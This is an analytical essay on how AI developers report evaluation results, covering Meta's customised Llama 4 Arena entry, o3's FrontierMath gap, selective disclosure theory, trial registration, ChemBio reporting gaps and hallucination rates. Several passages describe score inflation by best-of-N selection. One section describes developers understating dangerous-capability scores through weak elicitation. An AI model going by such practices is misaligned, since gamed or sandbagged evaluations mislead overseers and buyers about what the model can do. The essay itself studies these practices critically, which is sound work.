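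Arena published more than 2,000 of the battles and added the public version to the ranking. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* quotes an April 11 post by a social media user who found it in 32nd place. Best-of-N luck could not plausibly explain a fall of 30 places, since a difference of 17 points covered only four places in the experiment with identical Aya models. The votes for the experimental version may have been sound, but they measured a model that Meta had not released.

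It is less clear whether Meta broke the rules. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was customised to please human voters, and that Arena was changing its policies as a result. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* accused Meta of cheating but noted that Arena had not specifically forbidden customised models and that Meta had labelled its entry "Experimental". Under Arena's stricter current rules, a company that wants a ranking for a model available early on Arena must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. Arena removes the entry if the two differ.

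The problem may have extended beyond Arena. In January 2026, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, said that the Llama 4 results were "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. Suppose a developer has ten versions of a model whose scores on each benchmark vary with a standard deviation of 2 points. Picking the best version for each benchmark would raise every score in the table by about 3 points on average. If different versions score best on different benchmarks, no single version could reproduce the whole table.

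### FrontierMath and OpenAI's o3

A gap between two scores can be hard to explain, as with OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved about 25% of them. Epoch AI tested the released model the following April and measured about 10%.

By then, the arrangement behind the benchmark had already damaged trust in the first score. Branford and Kraft (2026) recount in *The Benchmark Trap* that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath and agreed with its developer to keep their partnership secret until the o3 announcement. OpenAI could see most of the problems and solutions, and had promised only verbally not to train the model on them. Branford and Kraft argue that this deal undermined the conditions for a trustworthy test. They are right about access, since nobody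 outside OpenAI could check whether it had kept its promise.

But the gap between the scores is weak evidence that OpenAI broke that promise. If o3 had memorised the problems, it should have done well in Epoch AI's run too, at least on the problems that both runs shared. Luck doesn't explain the gap well either. A score of 25% on 180 problems, the size of the earlier version of FrontierMath, has a standard error of about 3.2 points. The best of 27 independent runs would score only about 6.5 points above the average, less than half of the gap.

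The remaining explanations are differences in how the two organisations ran the test and in which version of the model they tested. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a more powerful harness, allowed more computing, or run the earlier set of 180 problems instead of the later set of 290 that Epoch AI used. The o3 that OpenAI released also differed from the model it had announced in December, because the company had since tuned it for use in products. Nobody has shown publicly how much each factor contributed. Even if OpenAI reported its own test accurately, its score could have been a poor guide to the performance customers would get.

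### Do published scores hold up?

If developers often inflated their scores by a large amount, independent testers should regularly get lower ones. The most direct check is Epoch AI's comparison of developers' scores with independent ones on GPQA Diamond, which found no significant differences. The individual results show how much inflation the comparison could have missed.

| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Difference | Epoch AI's standard error |
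|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

For each model, Epoch AI tested whether the published score differed from its own by more than chance would explain. With a standard error of 2.7 points, the test flags a difference only if it exceeds 5.3 points, and it has an 80% chance of catching an inflation of about 7.6 points. If a developer published the best of ten versions whose errors had a correlation of 0.5, selection would inflate the score by about 3 points, and the test would miss this roughly four times in five.

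Six of the seven GPQA scores that developers published are higher than Epoch AI's, and the average difference across all seven is 1.1 points. Mistral is excluded because it had not published a score, so Epoch AI used one from another evaluator that Mistral had endorsed. If the errors are independent, the average difference has a standard error of about one point, so the data are consistent with anything from no inflation to about 3 points.

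The true uncertainty is probably smaller, because much of each standard error reflects which questions happen to be in the benchmark, and the developers and Epoch AI used the same 198 questions. This makes large inflation even less likely, but it also makes a small upward bias in the developers' scores harder to dismiss. Such a bias need not be dishonest, since developers know their own models well and may run them with better settings.

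These results are evidence against widespread large inflation on GPQA Diamond, a public test that anyone can repeat. They provide less evidence about benchmarks with private questions or complicated harnesses, where developers have more choices and outsiders have more trouble repeating the tests.

A broader check is whether a model's scores are consistent with one another. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It assigns each model a single capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, α, which controls how sharply scores rise with capability. The predicted score is σ(α(C − D)). Here σ is an S-shaped curve from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

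On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, these predictions explained about 71% of the variation on average. So a single number accounts for most of the differences between models, and a developer that greatly inflated its score on one benchmark would stand out. But the method would not detect a developer that inflated all its scores by a similar amount, because its model would appear more capable overall. An unusually high score also does not prove gaming, since a model may be better at some tasks than others.

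Ho and colleagues found what they consider weak evidence that Anthropic and Google had optimised their models for different things. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. If the companies did optimise for different things, a table of coding tests and a table of image tests could both be accurate but favour different companies.

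### How accurate scores can add up to a misleading table

Suppose two models, A and B, are equally good on average across ten benchmarks. A is better at some kinds of task and B at others, so A's lead varies across the benchmarks, with a standard deviation of 3 points. If the leads follow a normal distribution, A's expected leads, from largest to smallest, are 4.6, 3.0, 2.0, 1.1, 0.4, −0.4, −1.1, −2.0, −3.0 and −4.6.

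A appears to lead by 2.2 points if its developer publishes only the first five results, and B appears to lead by the same amount if its developer publishes only the last five. Leaving out just the two worst results would still turn a tie into an average lead of about one point. The effect grows when there are more benchmarks to choose from. The best five of 50 would show a lead of about 5 points, and developers used 231 different benchmarks in their 2025 announcements.

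A standard deviation of 3 points is realistic for close rivals. In the Polish summary of OpenAI's November launch, Claude Fable 5.2's score minus GPT-6.2 Astra's had a standard deviation of about 2.6 points across three benchmarks, though three are too few for a good estimate. Claude won one of the three and lost the others, so either company could have chosen a benchmark that favored its model.

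Repeating A's five published tests would reproduce its 2.2-point lead, apart from measurement noise, because A really is better on those five benchmarks. By contrast, a gain that comes from luck in picking the best of N results tends to disappear in a fresh test.

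## Why does competition not force full disclosure?

A developer with good results wants customers to see them. In 1981, two economists showed that, under certain conditions, this motive would lead companies to disclose bad results as well, even if no law required it. AI developers rarely meet all of those conditions.

### The unravelling argument

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains the argument with boxes of apples. A box holds between 0 and 100 apples, and the buyer knows that the seller has counted them. The seller may say nothing or make a vague claim, but may not lie. Suppose the seller claims there are at least six. A seller with seven would have earned more by claiming at least seven, so the buyer concludes there are exactly six. By the same logic, the buyer concludes that a seller who says nothing has an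 empty box.

Suppose developers' scores on a benchmark are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and every developer wants readers to think as well of its model as possible. If none of them published, readers would expect a score of 50 from each, so every developer with more than 50 would gain by publishing. The silent ones would then average 25, so those above 25 would publish too. The average of the rest would fall to 12.5, then 6.25, until only a developer with a score of zero had nothing to gain. Economists call this unravelling.

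Disclosure depends less on competition than one might expect. Grossman thought it fairly obvious that good sellers in a competitive market would disclose to set themselves apart from bad ones. The surprising result was that a monopolist would disclose too, because buyers' suspicion of silence is enough to make it do so. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches the same conclusion about a salesman who can conceal data but can't misreport it.

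The argument holds only if readers know that the developer has a result and treat silence as bad news. Disclosure must also be free and truthful, and readers must agree on what counts as good news. Milgrom acknowledged that it was extreme to assume readers know a result exists, since this amounts to letting buyers verify the statement "I have reported everything I know."

### When readers can't tell who ran the test

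Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information whose release would change their firm's share price but not its future earnings. One answer, which Smith sets out in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, is that managers sometimes have no information and can't prove that they have none. A manager with bad news can then stay silent and be mistaken for one who has no news.

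Suppose again that true quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and that a test reveals it exactly. With probability p, a developer has not run the test. Developers that have run it publish any result above a threshold T and conceal the rest. The silent group therefore contains untested developers, whose quality averages 50, and tested ones with results below T, whose quality averages T/2. A developer with a result of exactly T gains nothing either way, so T must equal the average quality of the silent group:

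T = [50p + (1 − p)(T/100)(T/2)] / [p + (1 − p)(T/100)]

The solution is T = 100√p / (1 + √p).

| Chance that a developer ran no test | Results below this stay hidden | Share of silent developers hiding a result |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41 | 29% |
| 25% | 33 | 50% |
| 10% | 24 | 68% |
| 1% | 9 | 90% |

To check the first row, take 100 developers. Fifty have run no test and average 50. Of the other fifty, about 21 have results below 41.4, averaging 20.7. Together these 71 silent developers average 41.4, so one with a result of 40 does slightly better by saying nothing. Readers in this model are perfectly rational and know that some developers are hiding bad results, but they can't tell which ones.

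The remedy is therefore to publish a list of the tests run, even without the scores. If readers know that a developer ran a test, the probability p that it has no score for that test is zero, and unravelling can start again. Readers may then assume the worst about any score the developer withholds without a good reason.

Someone has to be able to check that the list is complete, though, or a developer will leave out the tests it did badly on. It also matters whether the developer is free to publish the score. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) considers a rule under which outside evaluators working inside a developer would announce the purpose and dates of a review but none of its findings. Developers might agree to this more readily, but readers could not tell whether the developer had dealt with any problems. Since the rule would keep good and bad findings equally secret, readers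 could not even take silence as a sign of bad findings.

A list could also discourage testing. In the 50% case, a developer that tests secretly can publish a result above 41 and otherwise stay silent, so readers credit it with about 59 points on average, compared with 41 for a developer that never tested. If lists show who tested, both average 50, and testing no longer improves a developer's image. Developers have other reasons to test their models, but some might skip a test that seemed likely to embarrass them. A required minimum set of tests would limit this.

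### Are readers suspicious enough?

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the theory of unravelling in a laboratory game. A sender held private information and could reveal it to a receiver or withhold it. The researchers also asked senders what they expected receivers to do, and asked receivers what they believed. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, so unravelling stopped well short of full disclosure.

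The stated beliefs help explain why. Senders who withheld more did so because of how they expected receivers to react, and on average they were right. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about withheld information, at least without repeated feedback. This was a simple laboratory game, and investors or professional evaluators may be warier than its players. Still, it shows that withholding information can benefit the sender even when the receiver has good reason to be suspicious.

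Even a few trusting readers can lead developers to hide low results. Suppose everyone knows that all developers ran the test, but a share λ of readers assume that a silent developer is average. The rest correctly infer that it is hiding a low result. If a developer cares about its average reputation among all readers, it will hide results below 100λ/(1 + λ). With 20% trusting readers, results below about 17 stay hidden, and with 50%, those below about 33.

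People who read AI announcements seldom get the feedback that might make them more sceptical. If a developer omits a score on a public benchmark, an independent tester may publish one later, and readers can learn from the comparison. But readers will probably never find out about an internal test result that the developer omits.

Limited attention causes a similar problem. Milgrom considered a buyer who can take in only k of a seller's N pieces of data. In one equilibrium, the seller reports the k most favourable, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. The reader of a release post with 14 benchmarks is in the buyer's position. In the earlier example, two models were equally good and one developer published its best five results out of ten, the smallest of which was a lead of 0.4 points. A sceptical reader would correctly assume that the developer's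 model led by no more than that on the other five, but only if the reader knew that those five existed.

### What disclosure costs a developer

Truthfulness is the best satisfied of the conditions for unravelling, at least for scores that outsiders can check. Disclosure is often easy too, when it means adding one more row to a table, but some results are harder to disclose.

Smith's lecture includes a model from Verrecchia's 1983 work in which everyone knows the firm has a result, but publishing it costs the firm a fixed amount, c. If results are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the firm conceals everything below 2c. So a developer that loses the equivalent of 10 points of perceived quality by publishing will hide results below 20. If it would lose 50 points or more, it publishes nothing.

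One such cost is that disclosure can help rivals. Dye, in *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures*, calls information proprietary if disclosing it reduces the present value of the firm's cash flows. According to Smith, much depends on whether good news for the firm is also good news for its competitors. A score that shows one developer pulling ahead may discourage the others, so that developer has a reason to publish it. A result that shows a new training method working helps rivals decide where to invest. This is a better reason to withhold the method than the score, although readers may need some details of the method to judge the score.

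Security is another reason not to disclose results. A newly found hole in a model's safeguards is hard to report safely, because even a general description may help attackers before the developer has fixed it. This justifies delaying disclosure only until the fix works.

Liability can discourage disclosure or encourage it. If a developer publishes a finding that its model behaves dangerously, people harmed by the model could use the finding as evidence that the developer knew of the danger. But Smith notes that managers may fear lawsuits for failing to disclose bad news promptly, and may want a reputation for being forthcoming. These motives help explain why firms generally disclose more bad news than the simple models predict. They may also explain why OpenAI published the UK AI Security Institute's unflattering findings about Astra, although it could not have counted on keeping them secret.

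The remaining disclosure cost is regulation. If a result shows that a model can help with a serious cyberattack or a biological weapon, a government may restrict the model. The developer's own safety policy may also require safeguards that make the product slower or less useful. Unlike the fixed cost in Verrecchia's model, this cost rises with the AI model's ability.

### When a developer may prefer to look less capable

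Nearly everyone agrees that higher is better for an ordinary capability score, such as one for coding. The benchmarks are often public, rivals publish scores on them, and outsiders can run them once the model is released. A developer that hides a poor score only briefly delays its discovery and may attract suspicion.

Everyone also agrees that a model shouldn't delete data without approval. But developers build many of their safety tests themselves, from material that outsiders don't have. Readers may not know that a particular test exists, let alone whether the developer ran it, so p is high and the developer can safely stay silent. Dye's model therefore predicts that developers will conceal risk findings more than scores on well-known benchmarks.

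Readers disagree about whether a high score on a test of dangerous capabilities is good news. A high hacking score may impress a company that wants to find flaws in its own software and alarm a regulator. Research described on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2018), Columbia Law School's blog on corporate law, examines senders who don't know what their audience prefers. This uncertainty alone doesn't stop unravelling, since a sender can still rank results by their expected payoff. But a sender that also dislikes risk will stay silent whenever silence is safer.

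Smith mentions a related 1990 result by Wagenhofer, in which a firm may disclose only moderate values in equilibrium if good news could provoke another party into harming it. An AI developer in this position would publish a hacking score only if it was high enough to attract customers but too low to bring restrictions. Readers who saw no score could not tell whether the model was weak or alarmingly strong.

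A developer that wants its model to look less capable can test it with poor prompts, few tools or a small computing budget, and accurately report the low score without withholding anything. It can also use best-of-N selection in reverse, by reporting the lowest of several scores from equally good versions. On average, that score understates the true one by as much as the highest overstates it. Developers also have a motive to make a model look more capable, because a frightening result can advertise its power. Which motive is stronger probably depends on how close the result is to a level that triggers restrictions. So a reader who suspects selection in a dangerous-capability test can't assume that the true score is lower than the published one.

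### Does registration work in medicine?

Drug companies are similarly tempted to publish only favourable trials, and rules requiring researchers to register trials in advance are meant to prevent this. Researchers can measure how well the rules have worked because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) holds an unusually complete record of trials. A company seeking approval for a drug must report all its mid- and late-stage trials to the FDA, which receives the plans before the trials begin.

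*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) compared the FDA's record of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, involving 12,564 patients, with what medical journals published. The FDA considered 38 of the trials positive, and journals published 37 of them. Of the 36 with negative or questionable results, 22 went unpublished, 11 were published in a way that suggested a positive outcome, and only three were published as negative or questionable. As a result, 94% of the trials in the journals appeared positive, while the FDA considered only 51% of all the trials positive. Selective publication raised the drugs' apparent effect by 32% overall, and by between 11% and 69% for individual drugs. Turner and colleagues couldn't tell how much of this was due to companies and researchers not submitting results and how much to journals rejecting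 them. AI developers publish on their own websites, so journal rejection can't explain the results they leave out there.

Companies ran these trials before registration was common. The public registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, but few researchers used it at first. In 2004 a group of leading medical journals announced that they would publish only trials registered in advance, and the following year the registration rate rose by 73% in five months. In 2007 a US law made registration compulsory for many trials and called for a public database of results.

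Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) then repeated the comparison for 30 trials of four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013. Journals had published all 15 positive trials. Of the 15 negative trials, seven were published as negative, six were not published, and two appeared only in a joint paper that presented a positive result. Journals had thus accurately reported 47% of the negative trials, up from 11% for the older drugs by the new paper's count.

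The inflation in effect size, which measures a drug's advantage over placebo on a standard scale, fell from 0.10 to 0.05. Relative to the true effects, which were smaller for the newer drugs, the inflation fell less, from about 32% to 21%. It disappeared when the researchers counted only the doses that the FDA had clearly approved. With four drugs, none of these figures is precise.

The paper's list of trials suggests more directly that registration helped. Twenty-two of the 30 trials have a public registry number, and all 22 appeared in a journal in some form, including the two in the misleading joint paper. Of the eight without a number, six went unpublished. But five of those six tested the same drug, vilazodone, so one company's habits could account for most of the pattern. Turner and colleagues also point out that lawsuits and bad publicity might have improved reporting without any new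 rules.

Compliance was still poor at the time. US authorities had failed to collect more than $5 billion in accrued fines for unreported results, and many journals that claimed to require advance registration still published trials registered late or not at all. Registration can improve reporting without enforcement, but large gaps can remain.

The first problem with the comparison to AI is that outsiders don't have a full list of an AI developer's tests, so they can't calculate the equivalent of the 94% and 51%.

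Tests are also easier to keep secret in AI than in medicine. The newer antidepressant trials had a median of about 440 patients, and a company can't easily run one in secret before registering it. An AI developer can run a benchmark privately in an afternoon, see the score, and only then register the test. It may also test hundreds of checkpoints, and a register of every run would be too long to be useful. A more practical register would cover the tests a developer intends to use in its release decision, with the version, settings and number of attempts fixed beforehand. Someone would need to compare the register with the developer's internal logs to uncover secret trial runs.

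An outsider can repeat a public AI benchmark as soon as the model is available, whereas repeating a drug trial takes years and hundreds of new patients. Registration is therefore most useful for AI tests that outsiders can't repeat, including many internal tests for dangerous behaviour.

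## What do outsiders still not know about capabilities and risks?

Tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon are among the hardest for outsiders to repeat. The questions may be secret, and the developer may have switched off the model's safeguards for the test, so readers have to rely on the developer's own account, usually in the system card.

### What chemical and biological test reports leave out

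After consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, academia and AI companies, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for these accounts in *STREAM (ChemBio)*. The standard covers benchmarks of chemical and biological ability and is a checklist of 28 questions in six groups. Some questions are alternatives, so at most 23 apply to any one test.

| Part of the report | What STREAM asks for |
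|---|---|
| Threat | The danger the test relates to, the results that would rule it in or out, and a sample question with an answer |
| Construction and grading | The number and type of questions, how graders scored the answers, and how far graders agreed |
| Elicitation | The exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, and the prompting and tools |
| Performance | Average or maximum scores, their uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions |
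| Comparison | Human scores and how the testers recruited people, or a reason for having no human comparison |
| Interpretation | The conclusion, the evidence that would have overturned it, forecasts, the time allowed for interpreting results before release, and any disagreements |

STREAM judges how well a developer describes a test, so a badly designed test could still earn full marks. If a detail would help attackers, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer give it to an independent body, such as a government institute, and print that body's statement in the report.

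*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the checklist to the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for a test of laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long questions about biological risk. The figures for the best-described test were 11 of 23 in Anthropic's report and 5 of 19 in Google's.

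Together, the three reports at least partly met 16 of the 23 criteria. No report met any of the other seven. None gave a sample question, fully described elicitation, or specified what evidence would have overturned its conclusions.

These omissions can hide real progress. In OpenAI's report, o3 and an earlier model, o1, both scored 59% on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments. OpenAI used an easier format, in which the model picks a single correct answer. SecureBio, which built the test, recommends a format in which the model must find every correct answer, though it published that recommendation only after OpenAI's report came out. When SecureBio later ran both models in that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

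Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the rest. The comparison favors the model on the virology test because the experts had taken the harder format. Anthropic's report included a private benchmark of 33 questions about biological weapons but gave no example question, so readers couldn't tell whether it tested recall of facts or the ability to plan. A score on 33 questions can have a standard error of nearly 9 percentage points.

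All three researchers had helped write STREAM, and some of their judgements were subjective, though they invited each company to dispute them. They deliberately chose companies that already reported in unusual detail. Their counts cover spring 2025 and don't show how the system cards for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 would do. The researchers had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed.

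### Do the results support the conclusions?

A developer could describe a test completely and still not explain why the result means its model is safe. Stein-Perlman (2025) made this criticism of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*. OpenAI had judged that its models could not yet help novices create known biological threats but were close to being able to. Of the four biology tests it reported for o3, one was nearly saturated, and o3 matched or beat human experts on the others. OpenAI didn't explain why such scores ruled out a dangerous ability or what score would have changed its mind.

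Anthropic published thresholds for many of its tests but mostly didn't explain what they meant. Stein-Perlman thought Google's hacking results looked low enough to support its conclusion, though Google hadn't said what would count as high.

Stein-Perlman also argued that weak elicitation made the models look less capable than they were. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research, counting one attempt per task, then recalculated it with several attempts and got about 0.72. How many attempts to count depends on what the test is for. A model that succeeds on one attempt in ten has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. The 65% is the relevant figure if the person using the model can recognise a working result and discard the failures.

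A poorly supported conclusion can still be correct. Outside researchers used better elicitation to raise a Meta model's score on one set of hacking tests from 5% to 100%, yet Stein-Perlman accepts that the model had no dangerous hacking ability. One reader of the critique argued that benchmarks don't require the long memory and continual learning that real projects do, so developers might be right to set a very high bar. That defence would be reasonable, but a developer that relies on it should say so and specify the bar.

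OpenAI's position on hacking has since changed. In September 2026 the company said that GPT-6 Astra had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that only trusted testers would initially get its most powerful cybersecurity abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Once a developer accepts that its model is dangerous, it has to show that its safeguards work instead of explaining why high scores are reassuring, but this is no easier to check from outside. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, could not properly test the final safeguards on GPT-5.5. OpenAI's announcement also doesn't resolve the complaint about biology. To do that, a developer would have to state in its system card which results would have led it to the opposite conclusion.

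### What only the developer can disclose

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, looked at seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental impact, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. They collected 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 later sources, 211 of them entirely from outsiders. They scored each on a scale from 0 (no evaluation) to 3 (enough detail to understand the result properly). They also interviewed ten people who worked for model developers.

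Developers' reports scored an average of 0.77, and outside evaluations averaged 2.64. The study's quarterly figures for the 186 release documents average only 0.56, so the 0.77 probably includes reports that developers published later. Part of the gap comes from how the researchers built their sample. They scored every release document on all seven subjects, but found outside work by searching for studies and leaderboards on those subjects. They also kept only peer-reviewed papers, which usually explain their methods. The scores therefore show where readers can find detail, but they don't show that outsiders have examined most models. Most outside work covers American models, followed by Chinese ones.

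Developers have become much less open about their environmental impact. Their average score for reporting it fell from 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 three years later. Reporting on bias has fluctuated more, averaging 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.09 in the third. One interviewee said that the environment had become "a touchy subject" and that companies stayed silent to avoid looking bad. Another said that evaluations often happen only if they help sell the product, affect business results or meet a legal requirement.

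Outsiders can study bias by giving a model prompts and comparing its answers, but this method doesn't show where the training data came from, how much computing power the developer used, or how many people labelled the data and in which countries. Only 8% of the release documents mentioned the working conditions of data labellers and moderators, and outsiders had published almost nothing on the subject. Even developers may lack some facts. One interviewee said some computing providers wouldn't reveal a data centre's postcode, which makes its environmental impact harder to estimate.

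*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 kinds of disclosure about how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were in a middle group that averaged 36.

| Edition | Average score |
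|---|---|
| 2023 | 37 |
| 2024 | 58 |
| 2025 | 41 |

Changes in method explain some of the rise and fall. In 2024 companies prepared reports for the index and revealed new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators. In 2025 the researchers had to gather information themselves for six of the companies, including Anthropic. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) also sets stricter criteria for several indicators and adds companies. xAI and Midjourney, the newcomers with the lowest scores, don't account for most of the drop, since leaving them out would raise the 2025 average only to about 45.5. Some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, for instance, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

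No company in the index adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, so readers could not judge how much contamination had raised any of the published scores.

### Models that outsiders can't test

Outsiders can't run even public benchmarks on an unreleased model, so they depend on what the developer announces. On December 5, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the affected algorithms or disclose their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, a newer set of algorithms designed to resist quantum computers.

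The security argument for withholding the methods is strong, because attackers could use a published weakness as soon as exploiting it became practical, while replacing encryption takes much longer. OpenAI and Anthropic expect to need until the first half of 2027 to replace theirs. The companies defended the tests as a way to learn what their models can do before release and to give defenders time to act. The US National Security Agency (NSA) had asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research, according to a New York Times report cited in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). Suspending it would have reduced the number of dangerous findings that could leak, but the developers would have known less about their own models.

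Outsiders had some confirmation that the findings were real. On December 2, the NSA and two other parts of the US government said that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. But the companies had consulted the government closely on what to disclose, so the government's statement is not fully independent of theirs.

The secrecy also had a downside. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) describes how outsiders tried to work out what was wrong. Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, advised people to assume that RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the two main methods of web encryption, were both affected. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from the NSA's guidance that the problem might be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were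 reading too much into the official advice. Soghoian feared panic would lead to rushed upgrades that cost more and bring down important systems.

Valsorda's guess may be wrong, but it shows how advice to defenders can point to what a government wants to keep secret. According to the timeline in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (2026), Google and Mozilla had announced by December 3 that they would move away from P-256, a common elliptic curve. If P-256 was the weak point, keeping its name secret gave little protection by then, though keeping the method secret still helped.

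In *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, Knodel (2026) argued that commentators should have waited for orderly disclosure instead of speculating. Her main example was a set of Anthropic papers on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind the post-quantum standards. Anthropic shared the findings privately with cryptographers before publishing them on November 30, and a review group found no practical break. Waiting worked in that case because outsiders could soon read the papers. The December statement, however, gives no date for publishing the withheld findings.

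In July 2026, Anthropic published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, which describes an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and another on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected systems in use. Publishing harmless attacks and withholding dangerous ones makes sense, but it leaves the most serious results out of the public record.

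The companies could prove when they made their discoveries without helping attackers. A developer can publish a hash, a short string of characters computed from a document, and release the document later to prove what it contained when the hash was published. The document must include enough random text that nobody can guess its contents and check the guess against the hash. In November the blockchain entrepreneur Charles Hoskinson posted a hash of the title of Anthropic's lattice paper without adding random text, and by the next morning someone had worked out the title.

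### How often do models guess?

Independent tests can reveal behaviour that ordinary benchmark scores don't show. Most benchmarks don't penalise wrong answers, so a model that doesn't know the answer should always guess to maximise its score. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge by Artificial Analysis, adds a point for each correct answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and gives nothing for declining. On average, a model gains points by answering only when it is more than 50% likely to be right.

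The test also measures how often a model answers wrongly when it could have admitted ignorance. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* calls this the hallucination rate and defines it as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not fully correct. If a model gets 60 questions right, gets 10 wrong and declines 30, its rate is 10/40, or 25%. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero, so the rate is meaningful only alongside accuracy.

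By early November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. Claude Fable 5.1 was the most accurate model but guessed far more. The published figures imply roughly these results for every 100 questions.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partly correct | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 37 | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | about 69% |

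Later that month, GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second to Claude Fable 5.2 in accuracy on this test, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) had measured a hallucination rate of 51% for the earlier GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates aren't directly comparable with those in the table because Artificial Analysis removed saturated questions from the test in October.

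Contamination doesn't seem to distort the results much. Across 86 models, net scores on the public and private questions differed by an average of 0.2 points.

Developers' announcements contained little that readers could compare with these rates. On unsupported claims, Google gave only a ratio from internal tests that outsiders can't repeat. That ratio favoured Carbon over Argon, but on the outside test Carbon's rate was nearly three times Argon's. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists nine benchmarks from OpenAI's launch graphs for GPT-6.2, none of which is a separate hallucination rate. One of them, the legal test Harvey LAB-AA, gives no credit for work that contains a material hallucination, so hallucinations lower the score, but readers can't see by how much.

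### Consequences for a buyer, a regulator and a forecaster

A buyer needs to know what a wrong answer costs. If a correct answer is worth $1 and a declined question is worth nothing, Fable 5.1 is worth more than Carbon on these questions as long as each wrong answer costs less than about 50 cents. Above that, Carbon is the better choice even though it answers fewer of them correctly. A company that wants ideas for an advertising campaign might prefer Fable, while a law firm that has to check every citation might prefer Carbon. The test uses difficult questions, so a buyer should repeat the comparison with questions from its own work.

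A regulator may be able to demand information the public can't get. It should first ask for facts that outsiders can't learn through testing, such as the overlap between training data and benchmarks. Wan and colleagues don't expect market forces to close many of these gaps. The evidence that rules would help is suggestive but thin. Companies that had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI scored slightly higher on the Transparency Index, but they may have been more open to begin with.

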